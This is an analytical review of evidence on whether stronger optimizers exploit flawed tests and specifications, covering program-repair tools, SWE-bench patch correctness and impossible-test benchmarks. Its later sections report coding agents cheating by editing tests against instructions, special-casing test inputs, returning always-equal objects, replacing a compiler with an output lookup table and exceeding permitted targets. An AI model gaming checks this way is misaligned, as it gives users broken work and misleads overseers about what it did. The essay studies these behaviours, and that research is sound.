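The extended tests are also a specification, and they have faults too. Liu and colleagues found mistakes in HumanEval's original reference solutions, and Gupta and Joshi report that these affect 11% of the solutions. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) notes that several tasks in these benchmarks have wrong tests or ambiguous descriptions, which penalize models for reasonable readings of the task. One HumanEval program, for example, failed because it raised an error on an empty list instead of returning an empty list.

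*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* gives the best estimate of how often programs that fail extra tests are actually wrong. Its audit covered all 2,821 programs that passed the MBPP tests during one model's training but failed the extra ones. Only 48% were verifiably wrong. Most of the others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task doesn't allow, expected an unstated convention or hit a resource limit. The estimate fell from 69% to 48% as the audit found more of these faults. The verifiably wrong share was 45% and 63% for two other models.

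Stroebl and colleagues expect ambiguous tasks to affect weak and strong models about equally, though they did not test this. Even if they are right, the false-acceptance rate is in trouble. Suppose that the extended tests wrongly fail 5% of all correct programs, and that the true false-acceptance rate is 2% for both models in the table's first set of tasks. Out of 1,000 programs, the weak model has 100 correct ones, of which the extended tests mislabel 5. The strong model has 900 correct ones, of which they mislabel 45. The measured false-acceptance rates are then

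- weak model: (18 + 5) / (900 + 5) = 2.5%
- strong model: (2 + 45) / (100 + 45) = 32%

That is close to the entire range Iyengar reports, and it comes from labelling errors alone. The wrong share is also too high in this example, at 19% and 5% instead of 15% and 0.2%, but it still ranks the models correctly.

Labelling errors are unlikely to explain everything. HumanEval+ appears to be cleaner than MBPP+, because *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* describes the remaining failures on HumanEval+ as ordinary logic errors, such as a loop that stops one step early. Stroebl and colleagues also dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every passing program from every model failed the extended tests, a sign that the tests were broken. But that filter misses tests that wrongly reject only some correct programs. The rise in the false-acceptance rate on test suites is therefore weaker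 evidence for the growth view than a correlation of 0.97 suggests. A stronger study would have people read a sample of GPT-4o's supposedly wrong programs.

The extended tests can also miss real bugs. Stroebl and colleagues argue that this would only widen the gaps they report. That is true of the gap between passing the tests and being correct, but not necessarily of the difference between models. If stronger models make subtler mistakes, more of their mistakes will get past both suites, and both measures will understate exploitation most for the strongest models.

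### Checkers that change over time

Comparisons across years can also mislead because people repair checkers between model generations. Suppose a test suite accepts 10% of an old model's wrong programs. Its maintainers then add tests that halve the rate for every model, and the updated suite accepts 8% of a new model's wrong programs. Exploitation seems to have fallen, but the old suite would have accepted 16% of the new model's wrong programs.

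Both figures are correct. The 16% is relevant to whether stronger search finds more unintended solutions, and the 8% describes what users face after someone has repaired the specification. Researchers need both to distinguish the growth view from the cheap-review view, so they have to keep the old checker and run new models against it.

Within each study, every model faced the same tests, so this problem doesn't affect the two trends, but it may affect comparisons between the studies. The maintainers of MBPP+ removed 21 broken tasks, and Stroebl and colleagues started from the remaining 378. Iyengar lists 399 MBPP tasks, which suggests that the broken ones are still in that data.

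### Differences in training

The models in these studies differ in much more than strength, because different companies trained them on different data for different purposes. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, Wang and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind a larger share of the correct answers from Llama-3.1-70B, a general model, than from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model less than one-fortieth its size. The larger model skipped steps and made logical errors more often. Anyone who measured optimizer strength by size would conclude that exploitation grows with strength, but the difference probably comes from the smaller model's specialised training.

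Models may also have seen the benchmarks during training, a possibility Stroebl and colleagues did not investigate. A model that has memorised one of HumanEval's faulty reference solutions could pass the original tests and fail the extended ones, which would raise both its wrong share and its false-acceptance rate. The strongest model in either analysis of HumanEval is GPT-4o, from 2024, so neither provides much evidence about newer models with far more training against checkers.

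Following one model through training avoids most of these differences. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often the checker wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Almost all the error rates in the studies they survey were measured on a fixed set of outputs, so they can't show whether the model is learning to produce mistakes that the checker misses.

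## What did the early program repair tools show?

Before language models, the best-known repair tools worked by *generate and validate*. The user supplies a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. The tool then takes four steps:

1. Run the tests and rank the program's statements by suspicion. A statement ranks high if it runs in the failing tests and seldom in the passing ones.
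2. Edit the suspicious statements to produce candidate patches, for example by deleting a line or adding a condition to an "if".
3. Run the tests on each patched program.
4. Return the first patch that passes them all.

A patch that passes every test is called *plausible*, whether or not it is correct. A plausible patch that leaves the bug in place or breaks something else is an unintended solution. Researchers ran several of these tools on the same bugs in large C programs, so we can compare different searches against roughly the same specification.

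### Patches that delete the problem

GenProg evolves its patches, RSRepair tries random single edits, and AE searches without randomness. Their developers reported that GenProg repaired 55 of 105 bugs, AE 54 of the same 105, and RSRepair all 24 it tried. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the patches and compared the outputs with the correct ones.

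| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the patches failed the tests they had supposedly passed, because the checker was faulty. Some of the bugs were in the interpreter for the programming language php, whose developers had written their test script in php. GenProg's test harness ran that script on the patched interpreter. If a patch made the interpreter crash, the script crashed too, and the harness counted the crash as a pass. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. A patched program could produce the wrong image and still pass, and 137 of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches passed this way.

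Most of the plausible patches were wrong too, this time because of a fault in the specification. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion or to making a function return early. Often the failing test was the only one that used the broken feature, so removing the feature eliminated the failure without causing any other test to fail. One libtiff patch removed a faulty check for integer overflow, reopening a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

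Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or inserts an early return. Kali had fewer than 1,700 candidate patches to try per bug, while the other tools appear to have had tens of thousands. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3. The older tools could make more kinds of edits but did no better. AE had the same results as Kali, and GenProg found plausible patches for 18 bugs and correct ones for 2.

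These loopholes took little work to close once someone found them. Qi and colleagues repaired the harness, added tests that the wrong patches fail, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches. This fits the view that reviewing for exploits takes little effort, but the user still ends up with no repair. GenProg's search space seems to contain no correct patch for most of these bugs, so any patch it produced for them would be wrong.

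GenProg's results came out in 2012, but nobody checked whether the patches were correct until three years later. Other researchers cited the 55 repairs as fact. One group had developers work with some of the patches to measure how easy they were to maintain, and Qi and colleagues found no indication that any of those developers thought the patches were incorrect.

### Larger search spaces and blocking

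Long and Rinard, who also worked on the Kali study, built two tools with richer edits, SPR and Prophet. These tools can make edits such as adding a condition to an existing "if", making a statement run only in certain cases, or swapping one variable for another. Both search the same space of candidate patches, but in a different order. SPR follows hand-written rules, such as trying changes to conditions first, while Prophet ranks candidates by their resemblance to past human fixes.

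Long and Rinard tested the effect of enlarging the search space. They excluded 36 of the 105 "bugs" because these were deliberate changes to the software, and built 16 search spaces for each of the remaining 69. The spaces covered the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements, with or without a richer set of conditions, and with or without a richer set of replacement expressions. For 45 bugs, none of the spaces contained a correct patch. They ran both tools on the other 24 bugs in every space, with a limit of 12 hours per run. The runs took over 9,000 hours of computing time in total.

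No bug had more than four correct patches in any search space. Plausible patches were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. For php, plausible patches were tens of times as common, and for three php bugs every plausible patch was correct. Long and Rinard attribute this to php's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while the next largest has 773. In the standard search space of 200 statements and basic edits, Prophet found 285 plausible patches for php, 18 of them correct, and 2,564 for the other programs, 7 of them correct.

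A wrong patch *blocks* a correct one that is further down the tool's list. The wrong patch passes the tests and the tool stops, so the user never sees the correct one. The table combines the results for php and the other programs, and shows for how many of the 24 bugs each tool delivered a correct patch, a wrong patch, or nothing within 12 hours.

| Search space | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | Prophet: correct / wrong / nothing | SPR: correct / wrong / nothing |
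|---|---|---|---|
| 100 statements, basic edits | 16 | 12 / 7 / 5 | 9 / 10 / 5 |
| 200 statements, basic edits (standard) | 19 | 15 / 7 / 2 | 11 / 10 / 3 |
| 200 statements, richer conditions | 19 | 11 / 11 / 2 | 11 / 10 / 3 |
| 300 statements, all edits | 23 | 10 / 12 / 2 | 9 / 12 / 3 |
| 2,000 statements, all edits | 24 | 6 / 11 / 7 | 7 / 9 / 8 |

Expanding the search space from 100 to 200 statements helped both tools. Expanding it further added correct patches for five more bugs to the space, but Prophet delivered correct patches for nine fewer. Wrong patches blocked correct ones for four bugs in the standard space and for 11 in the largest.

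The richer conditions show blocking most clearly, because they made no new bugs repairable and caused no extra timeouts. In the standard space, a new condition can only test whether a variable equals, or doesn't equal, a value that it took in a failing test. The richer set also allows "less than" and "greater than", and comparisons between two variables. The tests cannot distinguish many of these conditions. If x is 5 and y is 3 in the only test that matters, then patches using "x equals 5" and "x is greater than y" both pass or both fail. With the richer set, Prophet's plausible patches rose from 2,849 to 11,415, and it lost four of its 15 correct repairs. Three of those four were in php, despite its suite of 8,471 tests.

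SPR, however, lost nothing to the richer conditions. In the largest space it did deliver fewer correct patches, but mainly because it ran out of time. It delivered 9 wrong patches there, against 10 in the standard space. A timeout leaves the user without a repair, which is a nuisance, but it isn't specification exploitation. Long and Rinard's well-known result, that a larger space can yield fewer correct patches, therefore combines two effects, and only blocking supports the growth view. (The two are not fully separate. With more time, some of those runs might have ended in a wrong patch.)

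Long and Rinard also calculated how many correct repairs a developer would get by reading up to ten plausible patches per bug and stopping at the first correct one. With Prophet's ranking in the standard space, the developer reads 84 patches and gets 16 repairs, or about 5 patches per repair. If the same tool's patches come in random order, the developer reads about 10 per repair. In the largest space, even with Prophet's ranking, the developer reads about 11 per repair and gets only 8 repairs.

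### Patches that fail new tests

The researchers who judged GenProg's patches were building rival tools, which could have biased them, but Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's creators, helped run a separate study with similar results. That study, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* by Smith, Barr and colleagues, also from 2015, used short programs that students had written for six beginners' assignments in C. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor and one that a program had generated from a model solution. Two repair tools tried to fix 778 faulty programs using the instructor's tests, and each found patches for between 57 and 60% of them. The researchers then ran the generated tests on the patched programs.

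The median patch passed 75% of the generated tests for both GenProg and RSRepair (which the paper calls by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair). Patches were better when the tools had more of the instructor's tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was more likely to break things than to fix them.

One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's program gave no answer for some inputs, such as 8, 2 and 6. In one run that used the generated tests for the repair, GenProg produced a patch that returns the third number in most cases where the second is smaller than the first. Only one test had a second number smaller than the first, and its input was 2, 0 and 1, for which the third number is the median. Given 6, 2 and 8, the patched program returns 8, while the student's original correctly returned 6. Another run with a different random seed found a patch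 that works for all inputs. Both patches passed the tests, so which one the user got depended on the random seed.

If a patch's quality depends on luck, one remedy is to run the tool many times and choose each output by a vote among the patches. Smith and colleagues tried this with up to 20 patches per program, but it barely helped because the patches tended to be wrong in the same places. Overfitting to tests is evidently not unique to blind search, since the students' final versions did not do significantly better on the generated tests than the tools' patches, even though the students could read the assignment and the tools could not.

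### Repair by symbolic constraints

Another family of tools works out what the repaired code must compute before writing it. Angelix replaces a suspicious expression with an unknown and calculates which values of the unknown would make the tests pass. A program synthesizer then builds an expression that takes those values. This is more systematic than trying random edits, but the tests are still the only source of information about what the program should do. Suppose they require only that the expression equal 1 when x is 1 and y is 2. Then both y − x and x would pass. If the original code said x − y, Angelix would probably produce y − x, because it is designed to favor small changes.

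Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, compared Angelix with its predecessor SemFix, and with two versions of Angelix that used other synthesizers, CVC4 and Enumerative. They counted a patch as overfitting if it failed even one held-out test. (This makes their percentages impossible to compare with the 75% above, which is a share of tests rather than of patches.)

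| Tool | Overfitting patches, student programs | Overfitting patches, competition programs |
|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 75% | 54% |
| SemFix | about 90% | 68% |
| CVC4 | 80% | 84% |
| Enumerative | 81% | 87% |

Angelix did best on both sets. Le and colleagues suggest that CVC4 and Enumerative did worse partly because they ignore the original expression, so their replacements can look nothing like it. Preferring small changes is a crude way to guess what the programmer meant, but it adds information that the tests lack.

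Le and colleagues also enlarged the search space by letting Angelix change more expressions at once. On the competition programs, raising the limit from two to three increased the overfitting share from 54% to 86%, and the number of patches that passed every held-out test fell from 37 to 12. With a limit of four, the share was 82%. These results are weak support for the growth view, for two reasons. The student programs showed no such rise. And on the competition programs, a seemingly minor change had nearly as large an effect, so the rise is poor evidence about the size of the search space. Angelix normally begins with two tests and adds others as needed. When it used all the tests from the start, the overfitting share rose to 81%, although these programs came with only about three tests each.

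### Which kinds of strength raised the wrong share?

A larger search space raised the share of wrong patches for Prophet, but not clearly for SPR. Of the patches Prophet delivered for the 24 bugs, 32% were wrong in the standard space and 65% in the largest. SPR's share rose from 48% to 56%, which is not a significant change with so few bugs. Both tools' true shares must be higher, because the comparison leaves out the 45 bugs for which no space contained a correct patch, and any plausible patch for those bugs would have been wrong.

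In the standard space, Prophet and SPR had the same candidates and the same tests, so the rate fell from 48% to 32% entirely because Prophet tried the candidates in a better order. Prophet lost this advantage in the larger spaces. With richer conditions, each tool delivered 11 correct patches, and in the largest space Prophet delivered one fewer than SPR. Prophet's ranking could pick out a correct patch among a few hundred plausible ones, but not among several times as many.

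The failure of voting suggests that more attempts made little difference. The early tools offer almost no evidence about training against the checker. GenProg came closest to such training, since it used the number of passed tests to guide its evolutionary search. But most of the bugs had only one failing test, so a candidate patch's score could barely improve until it passed every test, and GenProg did no better than random search.

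In practice, developers improved several things at once. Prophet had a richer space of candidate patches than GenProg and a much better way of ordering them, and it correctly patched 15 of the 69 bugs, compared with one for GenProg. Language models have since made the proposed patches much better, but some still overfit the tests. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) found that among patches that passed model-written tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's were wrong.

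## Do language-model coding agents exploit tests more as they improve?

A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it submits a result. Researchers often test these agents on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) that the project's developers have already resolved. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own patch.

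The specification consists of tests that the agent can't see. Some fail on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The others pass on the old code and should keep passing; they are there to catch patches that break something else. The developers wrote these tests to confirm their own fix, and a different fix can go wrong in ways they had no reason to test. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. The 500 tasks it kept make up SWE-bench Verified, which most of the studies below use.

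### Patches that pass but are wrong

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined the 877 patches that three agents had used to pass SWE-bench Verified tasks. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of their fix. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, they found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) were wrong. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. A difference in behaviour isn't always a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. If the undecided ones were all wrong too, the figure would be about 31%.

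One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When a certain setting was off, SymPy rejected ordinary points with an error saying that their coordinates were imaginary. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever that setting was off. The tests passed, but SymPy would now also accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates. GenProg's patches, too, often removed the feature that caused the failure.

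In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests, at about $1.60 per task, and checked the results by hand. They found 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks with inadequate tests. Of the 584 passing patches that agents on the public leaderboard had submitted for those tasks, 92 were wrong. In one case, the issue asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test only covered data missing from both inputs, so a patch passed even though it raised an error when data was missing from just one.

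The script that reads SWE-bench's test logs was also faulty. It misread entries that ran over several lines, and so missed some tests. Repairing it brought the number of wrong patches found on Verified to 169.

Neither study provides much evidence on whether stronger agents' passing patches are wrong more often. The three agents that Wang and colleagues compared passed 62%, 60% and 53% of the tasks, and 8.4%, 7.6% and 7.2% of their passing patches, respectively, failed the full test suites. The best agent had the highest failure rate, but the difference amounts to only about four patches.

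### Patches that maintainers would refuse

A better comparison of model generations is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. After adjusting for that strictness, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

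Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, but others were just wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 had many fewer test failures and more patches whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than the Claude models'.

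METR also estimates that the gap between the tests' pass rate and the maintainers' approval rate widened by 9.6 percentage points a year. It calls this weak evidence because the trend falls to 4.1 points a year, and is not statistically significant, when limited to models that were the best of their time.

Even a solid trend of this size wouldn't show that exploitation is growing, because the gap also widens when models pass more tests and maintainers reject the same share of passing patches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about 15 months later, passed on 63. If maintainers had rejected half of each model's passing patches, the gap would have grown from 16 points to 33, or about 14 points a year. The estimate of 9.6 points a year is lower, so there is no sign that the rejected share rose.

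### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark partly because its tests reject some correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 couldn't solve reliably in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, often because the tests demanded details that the description never mentioned. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.

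The other reason is that models have seen the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the developers' fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and in its written reasoning it mentioned the software version that introduced the parameter. A model that remembers the developers' fix does not need to overfit, so memory may make newer models' wrong share on SWE-bench look too low.

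OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. The company's AI-assisted audit found that tests that let incomplete fixes through were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, while human reviewers put the figure at 9.4%.

### Accidental overfitting and special-casing

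A wrong program can pass its tests by accident, when its author misunderstood something the tests don't cover. It can also pass by *special-casing*, which means including code that serves only to satisfy the tests, such as a branch that recognises a test's input and returns the expected output. On SWE-bench, most wrong patches that pass are probably accidents, since the agent can't see the tests.

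Researchers often compare an agent's score on the tests it can see with its score on hidden ones. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that failing the hidden tests isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking, and counts a program as a hack only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that fit them.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 systems from scratch, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined features in ways the written description required. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on the visible tests. Weaker models did much worse than stronger ones on the hidden tests, though even the strongest scored lower there than on the visible tests.

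Most of that gap was accidental. A typical database program could join tables, group rows and filter groups, but failed when one query needed all three, because the agent had written each feature separately. One such program scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones. Weaker models wrote more programs of this kind, which agrees with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that they have a higher wrong share.

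Special-casing was rare in SpecBench, but one case was extreme. An agent asked to write a compiler instead built a lookup table of the expected outputs for the visible test programs. This table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search program around the agent kept the version with the highest visible score, so it discarded the real compiler. Picking the best accepted candidate contributed to this failure as much as the model did.

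More search did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse over successive steps. When Zhao and colleagues improved the visible tests by adding ones that combined features, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap rose by 25 points.

So accidental overfitting falls as models improve, at least on a fixed set of tasks. Larger tasks can offset this. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

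### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures deliberate exploitation without judging each program, by using tests that contradict the task description. Suppose the description implies that f(2) is 4. In the *one-off* version of the task, the test for f(2) expects 5. In the *conflicting* version, one test expects 4 and another expects 5. The agent's instructions are to follow the description, and to stop and report the problem if the tests are wrong. Any program that passes must violate the description, so the paper calls the pass rate the cheating rate, and the ideal score is zero.

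Each version combines 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that the developers' fix or the unchanged code could still pass. Unlike in ordinary SWE-bench, the agents could read and edit the tests, though the instructions forbade editing them. Agents had up to ten submissions and were shown which tests had failed.

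More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, which had the best scores on the original tasks, cheated on 54.0% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and 76% of the one-off ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The Claude models were an exception. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on 70% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, while the newer and more capable Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated on 54% and 48%.

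The agents used four kinds of exploit:

- editing the tests
- returning an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with
- keeping a hidden record of earlier calls, so that the same input can give different outputs
- special-casing the test's input

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 made substantial use of all four.

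Capability alone doesn't determine the cheating rate. Opus 4.1 is a better programmer than Sonnet 3.7 and could presumably find any exploit that Sonnet 3.7 can, but it doesn't cheat more. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's training changed how the models respond to a test they can't honestly pass.

Instructions also change how often the same model cheats, so capability can't explain these differences. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strict one. For o3 the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The prompt did not significantly affect scores on the original tasks. On SWE-bench the prompt had a smaller effect on cheating. Loosening it raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting the agent end the task by asking for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%,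 but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions instead of one modestly raised cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, from 33% to 38%, and honest success on the original tasks, from 80% to 83%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made the agents worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored the agents' performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but the other exploits still worked.

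These rates apply only to tasks where no correct solution can pass the tests, but such tasks also occur in ordinary benchmarks. The flawed tasks OpenAI's audit found make up about 16% of SWE-bench Verified, and many have tests that a correct patch would fail.

### Newer models

In November 2026, Ghosh ran three Claude 5.5 models on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks (*Truthgate*). *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for two models on Anthropic's own set of impossible coding problems. The table also includes the ImpossibleBench figures for two older models.

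| Impossible tasks | Less capable model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Sonnet 3.7: 70% | Opus 4.1: 54% |
| Anthropic's problems, no added instruction | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| Anthropic's problems, told not to exploit tests | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, both versions | Haiku 5.5: 1.7% | Sonnet 5.5: 21.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, both versions | Sonnet 5.5: 21.7% | Opus 5.5: 2.8% |

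The more capable model exploited the tests less in every row but one. The exception is Sonnet 5.5, whose 39 exploits were all special cases. A small change in the instructions again had a large effect. On 60 one-off tasks, adding one sentence that forbade special-casing cut Sonnet 5.5's exploits from 22 to 1. Sentences saying its work would be recorded or reviewed cut them to between 6 and 8. Its success on the original tasks did not change.

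OpenAI reports an even larger drop for a different behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

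That caution seems right, because rates vary widely between settings. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and a judge model found that GPT-5.4 took them in 50.9% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 71.1%. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted exploits in 21 games, the same two models stood out for few exploits and many honest wins. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no exploits on one mathematics task and frequent ones on another benchmark. Where exploits were possible, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 used them most, usually by writing training data from the test questions, and the GPT models rarely did. *CheatBench* (2026) still finds a high propensity to cheat among newer frontier models in coding and several other fields.

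Reinforcement learning is the component of optimizer strength with the clearest link to deliberate exploitation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially increases how often they exploit specifications. Every frontier model it tested exploited some specifications, Grok 4 the most and Claude models the least. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman (2026) on which such training raised exploit rates from 0.6% to 13.9%. Since Anthropic and OpenAI also use reinforcement learning heavily, the falling rates in their newer models suggest that developers can offset the effect, at least on the kinds of test they measure.

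Deliberate exploitation therefore has no steady relationship with capability, unlike accidental overfitting. But capability does limit which tests a model can exploit. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated most on the impossible versions of originally easy tasks, though they had expected more cheating on harder ones. They suggest that even taking a shortcut in a large codebase requires some understanding of the code. If so, a stronger model with the same inclination to cheat would succeed at cheating on harder tasks, where people are less likely to notice.

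## Do program synthesizers overfit more when they can express more?

Many *program synthesizers* use a verifier that covers all inputs, whereas the tests used to check coding agents cover only some. The user supplies a logical specification and a *grammar*, which fixes the operations a program may use, and the synthesizer searches the grammar for a program that meets the specification. A richer grammar enlarges the search space while the specification and the verifier stay the same, so synthesizers offer a fairly clean test of one component of optimizer strength.

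### Learning from counterexamples

Many synthesizers use *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, which repeats three steps:

1. A learner proposes a program that gives the right output on every example so far. At the start there are no examples, so any program will do.
2. A verifier tries to prove that the program meets the specification on every input. If it succeeds, the tool returns the program.
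3. If the program is wrong, the verifier finds an input on which it fails. The tool adds that input and a correct output to the examples, then goes back to step 1.

Suppose the user wants the larger of two numbers, x and y. The specification requires the output to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The learner proposes x, which fails when x = 0 and y = 2. It then proposes y, which fails when x = 3 and y = 0. If the grammar has only comparisons and "if", the next proposal might be "if x ≥ y then x else y", which is correct.

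If the grammar also has addition, the learner might first try x + y. This fits both examples but fails when both numbers are 1. If the grammar has subtraction and multiplication too, the learner might then try x + y − xy, which fits all three examples but fails when both numbers are 2. The extra operations let the learner form more wrong programs that fit the examples, and each one it tries adds a round.

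Padhi and colleagues measured this effect with five synthesizers and six grammars on 180 problems. The task in each problem was to find a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true before a loop starts, stays true after every pass, and implies what the programmer wants to be true at the end. The smallest grammar allowed only equality tests between numbers, and the larger ones added inequalities, addition and various kinds of multiplication. Every run had a 30-minute limit.

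For every tool, richer grammars caused more failures on problems that the same tool could solve with a smaller grammar. For instance, the synthesizer CVC4 failed on 21 such problems when the grammar also allowed multiplication by a constant.

To find out why, the researchers recorded how many rounds one of the tools, LoopInvGen, needed. They compared pairs of successful runs on the same problem with different grammars, and the run with the richer grammar was slower in 65% of pairs. In 67% of those slower cases, the number of rounds was the same, so the delay came mainly from having more programs to search. The number of rounds rose in 27% of the slower cases, or about 18% of all pairs, so overfitting contributed to the slowdown but was not the main cause.

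The effect can be large, as on the problem fib_19. LoopInvGen solved it in 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds with a grammar of inequalities, but took 88 rounds and 68 seconds with the richest grammar. With a grammar of intermediate size, it found exactly the same invariant as with the richest one in only 57 rounds. With the richest grammar, it also generated intermediate conditions with clauses such as 2y = n, which has no obvious connection to the loop.

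This overfitting made the user wait longer or left them with no solution, but it never produced a wrong answer, because the verifier checked every input and sent any program that fitted only the examples back to the learner. This protection depends on the specification as much as on the verifier. The specification for a loop invariant can leave out little, because the programmer will accept any condition that is enough to prove the program correct.

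### Why richer grammars can need more examples

Padhi and colleagues define the *potential for overfitting* as the number of programs in the grammar that fit the current examples but don't meet the specification. They prove that this number can't fall when the grammar grows, because every wrong program that fit the examples is still in the larger grammar. The result doesn't show how likely the learner is to choose a wrong program.

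They also prove a *no-free-lunch theorem*. The earlier example of a program with 8 possible inputs, a yes/no output and 256 possible behaviours can illustrate it. A learner that doesn't use randomness always makes the same proposal after the same counterexamples, so we can count the proposals it could make:

- before any counterexample: 1
- after one counterexample: 8 × 2 = 16
- after two counterexamples: 8 × 7 × 2 × 2 = 224

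That makes at most 241 different behaviours. If the grammar can express all 256, there are at least 15 that the learner can't reach with two or fewer counterexamples, so a specification that demands one of them will need a third. The theorem generalises this count to any number of counterexamples, given a rich enough grammar.

But which problems are hard depends on the learner. Another learner could solve any one of these 15 immediately by proposing the right behaviour first. A rich grammar is therefore much less of a handicap for a learner that favours the programs people want. In the earlier formula, w represented this advantage, and Prophet gained it by learning from human patches.

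As a remedy, Padhi and colleagues propose searching several grammars together. Their PLEARN framework runs one copy of a synthesizer with the full grammar and others with smaller grammars, and returns the first solution any copy finds. As the grammar grew, each tool's failures first fell and then rose without PLEARN, but tended to keep falling with it.

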